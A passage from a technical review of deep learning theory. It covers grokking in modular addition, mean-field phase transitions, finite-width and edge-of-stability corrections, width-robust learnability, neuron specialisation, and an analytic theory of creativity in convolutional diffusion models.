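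These two explanations conflict over whether the weights must shrink for a network to grok. Kumar and colleagues' small network grokked even though its weights grew during training, so shrinking weights can't be necessary. The researchers argue that large starting weights matter only because they make training lazy. Their result also raises a problem for an account by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises. In this account, memorising and generalising circuits compete, and weight decay favours the one that needs less weight. The account correctly predicted that a network which has grokked will lose its ability to generalise if training continues on too small a dataset, but it doesn't apply to networks trained without weight decay.

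However, Nanda and colleagues' transformer never grokked without any regularisation. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) suggests how both results can hold. Training first converges quickly to the fixed-feature solution, then drifts slowly, among solutions that fit the data, towards one with better features. Weight decay can start or speed up that drift, but other influences can also cause it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

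### A phase transition in the Bayesian posterior

Rubin and colleagues went beyond the kernel and derived the features. They applied the mean-field idea, in which each neuron responds to a background that all the neurons create, to a two-layer network that samples from a Bayesian posterior. They trained it on the entire table with squared loss. The amount of training noise, $\sigma^2$, determines what the network learns, and lowering it has much the same effect as adding data.

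The symmetries of the task let them treat each frequency separately. Suppose a neuron responds to both input numbers with a wave of amplitude $r$ at some frequency. The probability of that amplitude is proportional to $e^{-S(r)}$, where

$$S(r) = P\Big(r^2 - u\,a^2\,r^4 + \tfrac{\gamma}{3}\,r^6\Big), \qquad u=\frac{2\sigma_a^2P^2}{N\sigma^4}$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons, $\sigma_a^2$ sets the size of the output weights, and $a$ is the fraction of the target that the network has not yet learned. The first term penalises nonzero weights. The second favours weights that help fit the target, and is larger when more remains to be learned. The third is a penalty that Rubin and colleagues added, and they chose its form to keep the frequencies separate.

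- When there is a lot of noise, $u$ is small and $S$ is lowest at $r=0$. The neurons vary randomly around zero and the network behaves like a fixed kernel.
- As the noise falls, $S$ develops a second low point at a non-zero $r$. For $P=401$ and $N=1{,}000$, it becomes about as low as the first at $\sigma^2\approx0.227$, and some neurons settle there. Their weights are cosines.
- These neurons reduce $a$, which weakens the second term and makes it less attractive for others to follow. The two low points therefore stay level for a while, with some neurons at each. Below $\sigma^2\approx0.175$, nearly all of them are at the second.

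Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. Vapour under pressure condenses in a similar way, because each droplet that forms relieves some of that pressure. While both kinds of neuron coexist, the unlearned fraction $a$ drops from 1 to about 0.7.

Vaintrob and Greenspan cite this as a major success of mean-field theory. They are right that the trigonometric features follow from the equations without being assumed. They also credit the theory with predicting the fraction of the data at which the network starts to generalise, and with very precise experimental confirmation, but Rubin and colleagues' paper contains neither for modular addition. Its calculation uses every pair of numbers, so there is no held-out data and no fraction to predict. Rubin and colleagues solved the equations numerically and noted that the cosines agree with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov, but they did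 not train networks on this task.

The training experiments used a second task, a cubic function of one direction in a 150-dimensional input space. In ensembles of 200 networks, the distribution of weights approached the predicted one as the networks got larger, and a sharp transition developed near $\sigma^2=0.18$. The networks began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, where a fixed kernel would need about 500,000. In a separate run with 600 examples, narrower networks also showed a delayed fall in test loss. These results give some direct support for a link between this kind of transition and grokking, though not on modular addition.

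### The order of the frequencies

Kunin and colleagues applied alternating gradient flows to the same kind of two-layer network. They represented each number $a$ from 0 to $P-1$ by the same list of $P$ values, rotated by $a$ places. This list is a sum of waves. They showed that a neuron grows fastest when it specialises in the largest wave not yet learned, so the network learns the waves from largest to smallest. The neuron's growth rate is proportional to the cube of the wave's size, so a wave half as large gives one eighth of the rate.

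They checked this with $p=20$, 18 neurons and three waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. Learning a wave of size $s$ should lower the loss by $s^2/p$, so the loss should step down from 6.56 to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. Gradient descent closely followed the predicted sequence, and the neurons formed one group per frequency.

Nanda and colleagues' transformer and most other experiments use one-hot inputs, which have a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. These inputs contain every frequency in equal amounts, so the theorem doesn't predict the order in which frequencies grow. Small differences in the starting weights must determine which one grows first. Kunin and colleagues also trained on the full table, so their result doesn't cover the delay between fitting the training pairs and fitting the test pairs.

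*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training to a final model that combines the contributions of different frequencies to choose an answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work had shown that waves can solve the task but had not fully explained why gradient training finds them. It derives the waves from statistics of the training data, for a two-layer network and a dataset with some corrupted labels.

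### Where the theories meet

| | Network and loss | Training | Prediction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Two layers; squared or cross-entropy | Gradient descent with a tiny weight penalty | Number of pairs needed | Experiments support $P^{5/3}$ |
| Kumar and colleagues | Two layers, squared; transformer, cross-entropy | Gradient descent; AdamW | Lazier training lengthens the delay | Yes, but no times predicted |
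| Liu and colleagues | Small teacher–student network | Adam with weight decay | Delay proportional to $1/\gamma$ | Yes, on the teacher–student task |
| Rubin and colleagues | Two layers, very wide; squared | Bayesian sampling, all pairs | Noise level at which waves appear | Not tested by training on this task |
| Kunin and colleagues | Two layers; squared | Gradient flow from tiny weights, all pairs | Order of waves and size of each drop in loss | Close, in a small simulation |

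The theories agree most closely on the limits of fixed features. Mohamadi and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues both find that a kernel needs a large part of the table, but their results are less independent than they look because both arguments use the same symmetry. The theories also agree on which features are learned, since Bayesian sampling and gradient flow lead to the same cosine waves in nearly the same network. This agreement is better evidence because the two training methods are so different. The transformer has these waves too, though Vaintrob and Greenspan note that it combines them slightly differently.

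Other results are compatible without supporting each other. Rubin and colleagues' transition happens in a fully trained network as the noise changes, while grokking happens over time with everything else held fixed, so one can't convert 0.227 into a number of training steps. The posterior treats all frequencies alike when $P$ is prime, so it has no counterpart to the order in which Kunin and colleagues' waves appear.

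For the original transformer, nobody seems to have derived the time of the jump, or the smallest share of pairs from which it will generalise. These theories also don't explain why it used five frequencies out of a possible 56. The loss may be part of the reason. With squared loss and one-hot answers, a network has to reproduce a single spike at the right answer, and a spike contains every frequency. With cross-entropy, the right answer only has to score well above the others, and a few frequencies are enough for that. Weight decay then discourages the network from using more. A calculation that predicted the number of frequencies would have to include AdamW, attention and cross-entropy together.

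## Carrying results from limits to finite networks

The theories so far are exact only when some quantity is infinite or infinitely small. A real network might have 1,000 neurons per layer, 50 layers and a learning rate of 0.01. To apply a limiting theory to such a network, we need to know how far it is from the limit and whether that limit is the right one to compare it with.

### Corrections for finite width

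The most direct approach is to calculate the leading error of the limit and add it back. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, did this for deep fully connected networks. They start from the fixed-kernel limit and expand the probability distribution over trained networks in powers of one over the width $n$:

$$p(f) = p_\infty(f) + \frac1n\,q(f) + \text{smaller terms}$$

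The first term is the infinite-width theory, a Gaussian distribution over functions. It requires only the network's output and its first derivative with respect to the weights. The second term also requires the second and third derivatives. When it is included, the features change during training and the outcome depends on the learning algorithm, as in real networks. Roberts and Yaida stop at the second term because they found that the size of the corrections depends on the ratio of depth to width, $r=L/n$, which is small in most practical networks.

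A random linear network shows why depth matters. Suppose each layer multiplies the signal by an $n\times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, scaled so that the signal keeps the same squared length on average. After one layer, the squared length has a relative variance of $2/n$. The fluctuations multiply across layers, so after $L$ layers the relative variance is $(1+2/n)^L-1$.

| Layers $L$ | Width $n$ | $L/n$ | Relative variance |
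|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 400 million |

In the first row, the infinite-width theory is nearly right and a small correction is enough. In the last row, the output depends so strongly on the random starting weights that there is no typical behaviour to calculate. Roberts and Yaida say they checked all their formulas numerically, but they left the comparisons out of the book, so readers can't tell from it how accurate the corrected theory is for a trained network.

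The expansion can also fail at small $r$ if the limit is a poor starting point. It begins with frozen features and adds small changes to them. But in Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's calculation for modular addition, the cosine waves that solve the task form a second peak in the distribution of neurons, separate from the one at zero. Corrections calculated around zero can slightly widen or narrow the peak there, but they cannot produce the second one. The mean-field limit, in which features change even at infinite width, is a better starting point for a task like this.

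### When the order of the limits matters

The formula in the last example, $(1+2/n)^L-1$, has no single limit as the width $n$ and depth $L$ both go to infinity. It goes to zero at any fixed depth if the width goes to infinity first, and to infinity at any fixed width if the depth does. If they grow together with a fixed ratio $r=L/n$, it approaches $e^{2r}-1$.

Residual networks, whose layers add to a running total, can avoid this problem. In a linear residual network that divides each layer's addition by $\sqrt L$, the relative variance is about $4/n$ at any large depth. At a width of 100, that is 4% with either 100 or 10,000 layers, so one can take the two limits in either order. Simon and colleagues note that limits often commute when the scaling is sensible. Roberts and Yaida found that residual connections let deeper networks stay within the range of their theory.

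The choice of divisor still matters, as the table shows. The table adds up one contribution of size 1 from each layer, with these pointing either in random directions or all in the same direction.

| | Divide by $L$ | Divide by $\sqrt L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, 100 layers | 0.1 | 1 |
| Random directions, 10,000 layers | 0.01 | 1 |
| Same direction, 100 layers | 1 | 10 |
| Same direction, 10,000 layers | 1 | 100 |

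The random starting weights make layers contribute in random directions, while training can line these contributions up. If each layer's contribution is divided by the depth $L$, the random part disappears as the network gets deeper, and the signal follows an ordinary differential equation with depth in place of time. If it is divided by $\sqrt L$ instead, the random part remains, and the signal follows a stochastic differential equation. The part that layers learn in common must then shrink to about $1/\sqrt L$ per layer, or the total would grow without limit. Each layer therefore stays close to its random start even though the network as a whole has learned. The two width scalings differ in a similar way. A result about one of these deep limits need not hold for networks scaled for the other.

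Training time and weight decay give another example. Weight decay has no effect if it goes to zero while the training time stays fixed. If training continues indefinitely with a tiny weight decay, the network first minimises the loss and then finds the smallest weights that keep the loss at its minimum. By the *Omnigrok* formula for the grokking delay, a network that starts with weights twice the critical size generalises only once the product of weight decay and training time exceeds about 0.69. A theory that sends the weight decay to zero and the training time to infinity has to specify this product, because its value determines whether the network memorises or generalises.

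### The edge of stability

Gradient flow assumes infinitely small steps. To see what finite steps change, take a loss with a single weight, $L(x)=\tfrac12Sx^2$, where $S$ is the curvature. The gradient is $Sx$, so a step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta Sx_t=(1-\eta S)\,x_t$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if $1-\eta S$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which means $S<2/\eta$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At $S=190$, each step multiplies $x$ by $-0.9$, and after 50 steps 0.5% of it is left. At $S=210$, each step multiplies $x$ by $-1.1$, and after 50 steps it is 117 times its original size. Gradient flow would approach the minimum in both cases.

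The curvature of a neural network's loss depends on direction. The sharpness is the largest of these curvatures, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and others found that when each step uses the whole training set, the sharpness typically rises to $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovers there. They called this regime the edge of stability. One might have expected training to succeed only if the sharpness stayed well below $2/\eta$.

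*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with $\eta=0.01$. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then oscillated more and more widely along the sharpest direction, and the loss rose. But training did not diverge. The sharpness suddenly fell below 200, the oscillations died down, and similar cycles followed while the loss fell over the long run.

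No one has fully explained why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. The reason it falls again appears in the third derivatives of the loss, as earlier work by Alex Damian and others showed. Suppose the weights are displaced by $x$ from their average position $\bar w$, along the sharpest direction $u$. The gradient there is

$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+xS\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

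The middle term changes sign with $x$ and causes the bouncing. The last term has the same sign whether $x$ is positive or negative, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and moves them further when the bounces are large.

### Averaging out the oscillations

The individual bounces are hard to predict, especially when several directions reach the threshold together. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe only the average path. Over many bounces, $x$ averages to zero and $x^2$ averages to some value $\sigma^2$, which leaves

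$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\Big(\nabla L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\Big)$$

This smooth path is the central flow. It is gradient flow with an added penalty on sharpness. To find $\sigma^2$, they use the observation that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$. Only one value keeps it constant:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla L)}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

The two-weight loss $L(x,y)=\tfrac12yx^2-2y$ shows how this works. Near $x=0$ the sharpness is $y$, which gradient flow starting from $x=0$ would raise forever. Gradient descent with $\eta=0.01$ starts to bounce in $x$ once $y$ passes 200. The formula gives $\sigma^2=4$, so the bounces have a typical size of 2. A direct calculation agrees. The slope of the loss in $y$ is $\tfrac12x^2-2$, which averages to zero when $x^2$ averages to 4, so $y$ hovers around 200.

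In the vision transformer experiment, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow throughout but moved far from ordinary gradient flow. The predicted $\sigma^2$ also matched the measured size of the bounces. On several architectures, central flows accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of both gradient descent and RMSProp, an optimiser similar to Adam but without momentum. Where training goes in the long run therefore depends on the average squared size of the bounces and hardly at all on their other details. The central flow also explains how training makes progress while the loss sometimes rises. The bounces add about $\sigma^2/\eta$ to the loss, but the loss along the central flow falls steadily.

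This is a precise correction to gradient flow, and Cohen and colleagues tested it on realistic networks. But its derivation is informal, and it covers only training on the full dataset at every step. Similar behaviour occurs with random batches, but nobody has yet found a general central flow for that case. Using the flow also requires calculating the gradient and sharpness of the actual network, so it describes the path of training but does not predict test error. The sharpness penalty can change which solution training reaches, much as noise pushed the weights towards the wide end of a valley in Larsson's analysis. Simon and colleagues consider it an open question why lower curvature sometimes improves generalisation.

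### Learning at infinite width and at polynomial width

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) proves that infinitely wide networks in the mean-field limit can learn the same tasks as finite ones, up to polynomial factors. This result is less detailed than a description of the path training takes.

In their setting, each input is a list of $d$ signs, so there are $2^d$ possible inputs, and the target gives each one a value between $-1$ and $1$. A quantity is polynomial in $d$ if it grows no faster than some fixed power, such as $d^3$. For $d=100$, $d^3$ is a million, while $2^d$ is about $10^{30}$. For networks of a fixed depth, the theorem shows that three statements about a family of targets are equivalent:

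1. An infinitely wide mean-field network learns the target from a polynomial number of examples.
2. A network of some polynomial width learns it from a polynomial number of examples.
3. Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with a small error.

To link the three statements, Vaintrob and Hänni use the probability that a network with random weights already fits the target. For a network with $N$ neurons per layer, this probability falls roughly as $e^{-sN}$. They call the decay rate $s$ the reduced entropy, and all three statements hold exactly when $s$ is polynomial in $d$. Every target has a finite $s$, because a network can always memorise the full table of inputs, but memorisation may make $s$ exponential in $d$.

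**Cloning** turns a small network into a wide one. Replace each hidden neuron with two identical copies. A weight of 3 between two hidden neurons then becomes four weights, one from each copy of the first neuron to each copy of the second:

$$3\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

If the first neuron's activity is $z$, each copy of the second receives $1.5z+1.5z=3z$, as before. The sum of the squared weights is also unchanged, since $4\times1.5^2=9=3^2$. With $m$ copies, each of the $m^2$ weights is $3/m$, and both quantities are still unchanged. The weights from the input stay the same, and the output doesn't change because it is an average over neurons.

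An exact clone has zero probability under a continuous prior, so the proof allows small deviations. If the small network has $W$ neurons per layer, one needs to fix only about $d+W+1$ numbers for each neuron of the wide network. With $d=20$ and $W=10$, that is 31 numbers per neuron, however wide the network is. The rest can be random, because their effects almost cancel within each group of copies. A target that a small network can compute therefore has a low $s$. The posterior in the theorem also multiplies the training loss by $N$, so the balance between fitting the data and having probable weights is the same at every width.

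**Subsampling** turns a wide network into a small one. The output of a mean-field network is an average over its neurons, so a random sample of them gives nearly the same output. The sample has to be accurate on all $2^d$ inputs at once, but this requires relatively few extra neurons, because the chance of a large error on any one input falls exponentially with the number sampled. For example, if a network has one hidden layer and each neuron contributes between $-1$ and $1$ to the average, then for $d=20$ a sample of about 3,800 neurons is within 0.1 of the original on all million inputs, with 99% probability. For $d=40$ there are a million times as many inputs, but about 6,600 neurons are enough.

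Deeper networks are harder because what a layer has learned might be spread thinly over very many directions. Vaintrob and Hänni sort these directions by their eigenvalues in the layer's kernel. The eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 of them can be 0.01 or larger. The small network keeps what the sampled neurons have learned in the directions with large eigenvalues and uses fresh random noise in the rest. The proof shows that this substitution changes the output very little on any input. A mean-field network can therefore learn features in a few directions while remaining lazy in the others.

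Uniform convergence works for the small network that subsampling produces, even though it fails for large trained networks (see the first section). Applying it to the small network gives the polynomial bound on the number of examples.

### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that learning is Bayesian. Vaintrob and Hänni explicitly do not claim that practical training algorithms find the posterior. Parity, the product of all $d$ signs, shows why this matters. A small network can compute it by counting the negative inputs, with about one hidden neuron for each possible count, so the theorem implies that a Bayesian mean-field network can learn parity from polynomially many examples. But gradient-trained networks learn it poorly, as an earlier section mentioned, because the gradients contain almost no information about the target, even though the examples contain enough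 to identify it.

The bounds also become enormous for deep networks. They are polynomial at any fixed depth, but the exponent grows in proportion to the depth. If the exponent were twice the number of layers, for example, then with $d=100$ the bound would be $10^{12}$ for three layers and $10^{200}$ for 50 layers. Vaintrob expects that an extra stability condition would remove this dependence on depth, but this has not been proved.

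Other assumptions seem less serious. The activation function must be bounded, which excludes the ordinary ReLU, though one could cap the ReLU at a high value. Inputs are drawn uniformly from all lists of +1s and −1s, and the proof relies on earlier work for the existence of the mean-field limit. It covers infinite and polynomial widths but not widths in between.

Under these assumptions, the theorem rules out one worry about infinite-width theories, that infinitely many neurons might let a network learn things no reasonably sized network could. It doesn't show that a particular finite network will learn the same function as the infinite one. Subsampling produces a small network that agrees with an infinite one on every input, but training a small network from scratch could lead to a different solution with similar test error.

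### Neurons that specialise

Mean-field theory works best when many neurons share each role, so that no single neuron matters. But in some networks, a few neurons specialise in a feature while the rest stay close to random. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) gives a way to estimate when this happens without solving the full equations, though it gives only scaling laws, without constant factors.

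They start from the same idea as the reduced entropy. A Bayesian network can learn a target only when there is enough data to outweigh the low probability that random weights produce it, so the number of examples needed is at least proportional to the negative logarithm of that probability. Since this is hard to calculate, they consider several patterns that could produce the target, estimate how probable each is under random weights, and choose the most probable. In one pattern, neurons stay as random as in the prior. In another, all the neurons in a layer vary more strongly along a useful direction. In a third, a few neurons specialise.

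In this example, a network with two hidden layers is trained on a target that is a cubic polynomial along one unknown direction in $d$ dimensions. If no neurons learn features, the cost is about $d^3$. If $M$ of the $N_2$ neurons in the second hidden layer specialise in the right direction, each adds about $d$ to the cost, and the final layer adds about $N_2/M$, which falls as the share of specialised neurons rises. The table uses $d=100$ and $N_2=10{,}000$.

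| Specialised neurons $M$ | Cost of specialising, $Md$ | Cost of final layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |

The best choice is $M=\sqrt{N_2/d}$, or 10 neurons, which makes the total proportional to $\sqrt{N_2d}$. Fixed features give a smaller total only when $N_2$ exceeds about $d^5$, which is ten billion neurons here. This network has the standard scaling, so its infinite-width limit is indeed a fixed kernel, but that limit is irrelevant at any practical width.

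Alternatively, neurons in the first hidden layer can specialise in the direction while all those in the second respond weakly to the cubic polynomial. This pattern has a penalty of about $(N_1N_2d)^{1/3}$, where $N_1$ is the width of the first layer. In the example, it has the lower penalty when $N_1$ is below about 1,000, so widening the first layer should eventually shift specialisation to the second. Rubin and colleagues observed this shift in experiments. Before the shift, the number of specialised neurons in the first layer grew as the cube root of the layer's width, as predicted.

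Other predictions also held. In two-layer networks learning a cubic target, the number of examples needed grew in proportion to $d$, and the number of specialised neurons in proportion to $\sqrt{N/d}$. For an attention layer learning a cubic function of its tokens, the theory predicts that the number of examples needed grows as the square root of the context length, compared with linear growth for fixed features. Dividing the number of examples by the predicted scale made the learning curves for different sizes coincide.

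The method can fail if researchers don't think to include the true pattern in their comparison, and it doesn't yet handle several interacting features. Its lower bound can also become vacuous under mean-field scaling or with a very small ridge penalty, because networks may then fit the training examples without learning the target. Like Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem, the method describes Bayesian learning, so the experiments used noisy gradient descent with weight decay to match that setting.

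Specialisation also limits how well corrections in $1/N$ can work. If only 10 of a layer's 10,000 neurons specialise in a feature, the network behaves like one with 10 neurons for that feature, however wide the layer is. Deleting one of those 10 removes a tenth of the feature. If the number of specialised neurons varies randomly between training runs, it will typically vary by about $\sqrt{10}$, or a third of its value.

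### Many tasks in one network

Language models learn a huge number of things at once, so even a very wide model may not be close to the infinite-width limit for its task as a whole. Vaintrob conjectures that such a model may still consist partly of small circuits, each simple enough that the model's width is effectively infinite for it.

The circuits would affect one another by sharing resources, such as the total size of the weights. If a hundred circuits share a fixed total, each has much less than it would have alone. This would affect each circuit like a stronger penalty on large weights. In Bayesian learning, a stronger penalty also distinguishes mean-field scaling from standard scaling. A network with standard scaling could therefore learn each of its many tasks as if it had mean-field scaling.

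If this is right, the theory of a small task such as modular addition could apply to a similar circuit inside a large model, once one adjusts the strength of the penalty. The evidence so far is limited, since Vaintrob's main example is an artificial denoising task and a full analysis of it is not yet published. Vaintrob also expects exceptions, including circuits that depend on a few specialised neurons. One could test the conjecture by training a network on many unrelated small tasks, then checking whether the weights for each task match a mean-field prediction with a stronger penalty.

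### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists assume that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare it to solving a fluid-flow equation on a grid, where a finer grid takes more computation but comes closer to the true solution. On this view, finite width, depth and step size save time, memory and data but generally make a network perform worse. A finite-size effect with a general benefit that nothing else could provide would refute the hypothesis.

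The best evidence for it comes from networks with µP scaling, which improve as they get wider and approach a common limit. Some results seem to contradict it. When Vyas and colleagues widened a network on a fixed training set, its test error eventually rose. But that network was approaching a fixed-kernel limit, and a theorist could reply that the mean-field limit is the right comparison. Another apparent contradiction is that large learning rates sometimes improve generalisation. In full-batch training, however, the central flow, a continuous equation with a sharpness penalty, reproduces their effect on the training path, so the benefit does not depend on discrete steps.

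Small batches are a harder case because they gave higher test accuracy in Lau and colleagues' experiments, and nobody knows whether a noise-free method could always match that accuracy.

These replies also make the hypothesis difficult to refute, because whenever a finite network does better than its limit, one can propose a different limit or add a penalty that has the same effect. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely. A testable version would specify in advance which limit a given network approximates and how quickly the difference between them should shrink.

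## Competing proposals for extending the partial theories

Researchers disagree about how to extend the partial theories. Some want laws that predict averages such as test loss, while others want to know which algorithm a particular network has learned. A newer line of work derives a network's outputs from a known constraint on its architecture, without taking infinite limits.

### Average-case laws of training

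Simon and colleagues want to combine solvable cases, limits and empirical laws into one field called learning mechanics. They are optimistic because researchers know the architecture, data, loss and update rule exactly, and can record every weight and gradient during training. The obstacle is that the interactions are complicated.

They give seven criteria for the theory they have in mind:

- Fundamental: it starts from the rules of training, and any assumption about trained weights must eventually follow from them.
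- Mathematical: it makes unambiguous quantitative statements.
- Predictive: simple, repeatable measurements confirm it.
- Comprehensive: it covers training, internal representations and final weights in one picture, though not in every detail.
- Intuitive: it prefers simple insight to technical complexity.
- Useful: it reduces the tuning of training settings, helps people design datasets and supports safety work.
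- Humble: it is explicit about where it breaks down.

The kernel error formula is mathematical and predictive, for example, but it isn't comprehensive, because it only describes networks whose features never change.

Simon and colleagues also list ten open problems that they expect such a theory to solve within a decade. One is to predict scaling exponents before training. Another is to define a "feature" precisely enough to test the assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature is a direction in a network's activations and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold.

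A theory of a whole language model is a long way off, so Simon and colleagues hope for near-term progress from "local theories", each of which explains one part of the system. µP is one example. Others have led to new optimisers and to methods that use the tangent kernel to trace an output back to the training examples that influenced it.

### Training as a series of phase transitions

Developmental interpretability starts from singular learning theory. Its supporters expect training to pass through a series of phase transitions that depend on the geometry of the loss, with new internal structures forming along the way. Simon and colleagues think this community shares their goal but uses different tools, with more emphasis on Bayesian learning.

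The proposal would succeed if posterior probabilities predicted where gradient descent goes, but nobody has yet shown that they do in general. Carroll and colleagues did not calculate the training step at which their regression transformer would switch from its general method to memorisation, so predicting that step would be a good test.

### Renormalisation

Vaintrob prefers to start from mean-field theory. In a comment under *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), Vaintrob argued that the fixed-kernel theory generalises badly even with higher-order corrections, because these always start from a trivial solution.

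Vaintrob, Lauren Greenspan and others also want to use renormalisation, a method from physics for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales. Each step averages out fine detail and adjusts the remaining quantities to compensate. Most details stop mattering along the way, so systems with very different parts can follow the same large-scale laws.

The kernel theory provides a small example of replacing many functions with a single number. In step 1 of its error formula, a mode whose eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is far below the threshold $\kappa$ contributes about $\lambda_i/\kappa$, while a ridge penalty $\delta$ contributes $\delta/\kappa$. One can therefore delete all the small modes and add their eigenvalues to the penalty. The earlier example had one mode with eigenvalue 1, a hundred with eigenvalue 0.01, and ten training examples. Replacing the hundred small modes with a penalty of 1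 moves the threshold from 0.10 to 0.11 and the learnability of the large mode from 0.91 to 0.90, an error of about 1%.

It is less clear what to average out in a network that learns features. In *Opportunity Space*, a research plan developed with Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira, Greenspan (2025) accepts that there is no single right way to apply renormalisation to neural networks. The plan is to construct cases where the correct coarse description is known in advance, then test where each approach works.

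*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), by Greenspan and colleagues, aims for a guaranteed limit on how much the discarded detail can affect a network's behaviour. Such a guarantee is more ambitious than average accuracy, and more relevant to safety, because a dangerous behaviour might depend on details that rarely matter. The proposal is still mostly a plan. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post in the same series, describes the existing work as uncoordinated and hard to follow without a background in physics.

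### Training as a search for programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), Furman proposes that deep learning works because training searches for simple programs that explain the data. The ideal form of this search is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It uses every program that reproduces the data, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry it out, because there are infinitely many such programs.

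Modular addition shows how strong this preference for short programs is. Storing the answers to the 3,831 training pairs takes about 26,000 bits. A program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder might need only a few hundred bits, so it would get more than $2^{25{,}000}$ times as much weight. Nanda and colleagues' transformer also ended up using a general method instead of memorising the answers.

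Furman's other main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues analysed in 2020. One of its neurons responds to dog heads and takes input from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Another detects cars by combining input from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors to recognise many objects, much as a program reuses its subroutines.

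As Furman says, these examples show that networks *can* learn program-like solutions, but not that they always do, or that training consistently favours simple ones. Researchers also report only the mechanisms they find, which may be the most program-like. To test the hypothesis, researchers need to define what it means for a set of weights to contain a program, since individual neurons may not be the right units. Explaining how gradient descent finds short programs without trying them all would be a larger advance, and Furman thinks singular learning theory could help with this.

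Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem supports a version of the hypothesis for Bayesian learning, since their mean-field networks efficiently learn exactly the targets that a reasonably small network can compute. Hänni therefore thinks circuit size is a better measure of simplicity here than program length. But gradient descent learns parity poorly, even though a small circuit can compute it. To learn a simple solution, gradient descent must also be able to reach it in steps that each reduce the loss, as it can for a staircase target.

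### Predicting individual images

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) assumed that a network obeys certain constraints, calculated the best it could do under them, and compared the result with real networks. This approach did not require an infinite limit.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, it receives a mixture $z = ax+\sigma\epsilon$ of a training image $x$ and Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, with $a^2+\sigma^2=1$, and learns to estimate $x$. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves a little way towards its own estimate. The estimate with the lowest squared error is a weighted average of the training images $x_i$:

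$$\hat x(z)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|z-ax_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

As the noise decreases, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight. A perfectly trained model would therefore only copy its training set, so a model can produce original images only if it falls short of this optimum.

Convolutional networks can't reach the best possible estimate because of two constraints. Locality means the estimate for each pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. Equivariance means the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best estimate under each constraint alone and under both together.

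| Constraints | What the network compares | What it generates |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole image with each training image | Copies |
| Equivariance | The whole image with every shifted training image | Shifted copies |
| Locality | Each patch with training patches from the same position | Mosaics of patches in their original positions |
| Both | Each patch with training patches from any position | Mosaics of patches from anywhere |

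With both constraints, the formula has the same form, except that patches replace whole images and each pixel's estimate is an average over the patches' central pixels.

The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. Black pixels have the value $-1$, white pixels have the value $+1$, and each patch is 3 × 3 pixels. If the nine noisy values in a patch sum to $S$, the white patch gets $e^{2aS/\sigma^2}$ times the weight of the black one. With $S=-3$, the white patch gets 35% of the weight when the image is mostly noise ($a=0.1$) and less than a trillionth when it is nearly clean ($a=0.9$). In the finished image, each pixel must have the majority colour of its own patch.

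A huge number of images satisfy this rule. For example, images made of vertical bands at least two pixels wide satisfy it, because at least six of the nine pixels in every patch match the centre. From just two training images, there are about 4.9 million ways to arrange such bands in an image that is 32 pixels wide and whose left and right edges join up.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two types of convolutional network, ResNets and UNets, which they trained on digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces. They had to calibrate only one quantity to the trained networks, the patch size, which shrinks as the noise is removed. Given the same starting noise, the formula and the network produced very similar images. The median $r^2$, the share of the variation between pixels that the formula accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96.

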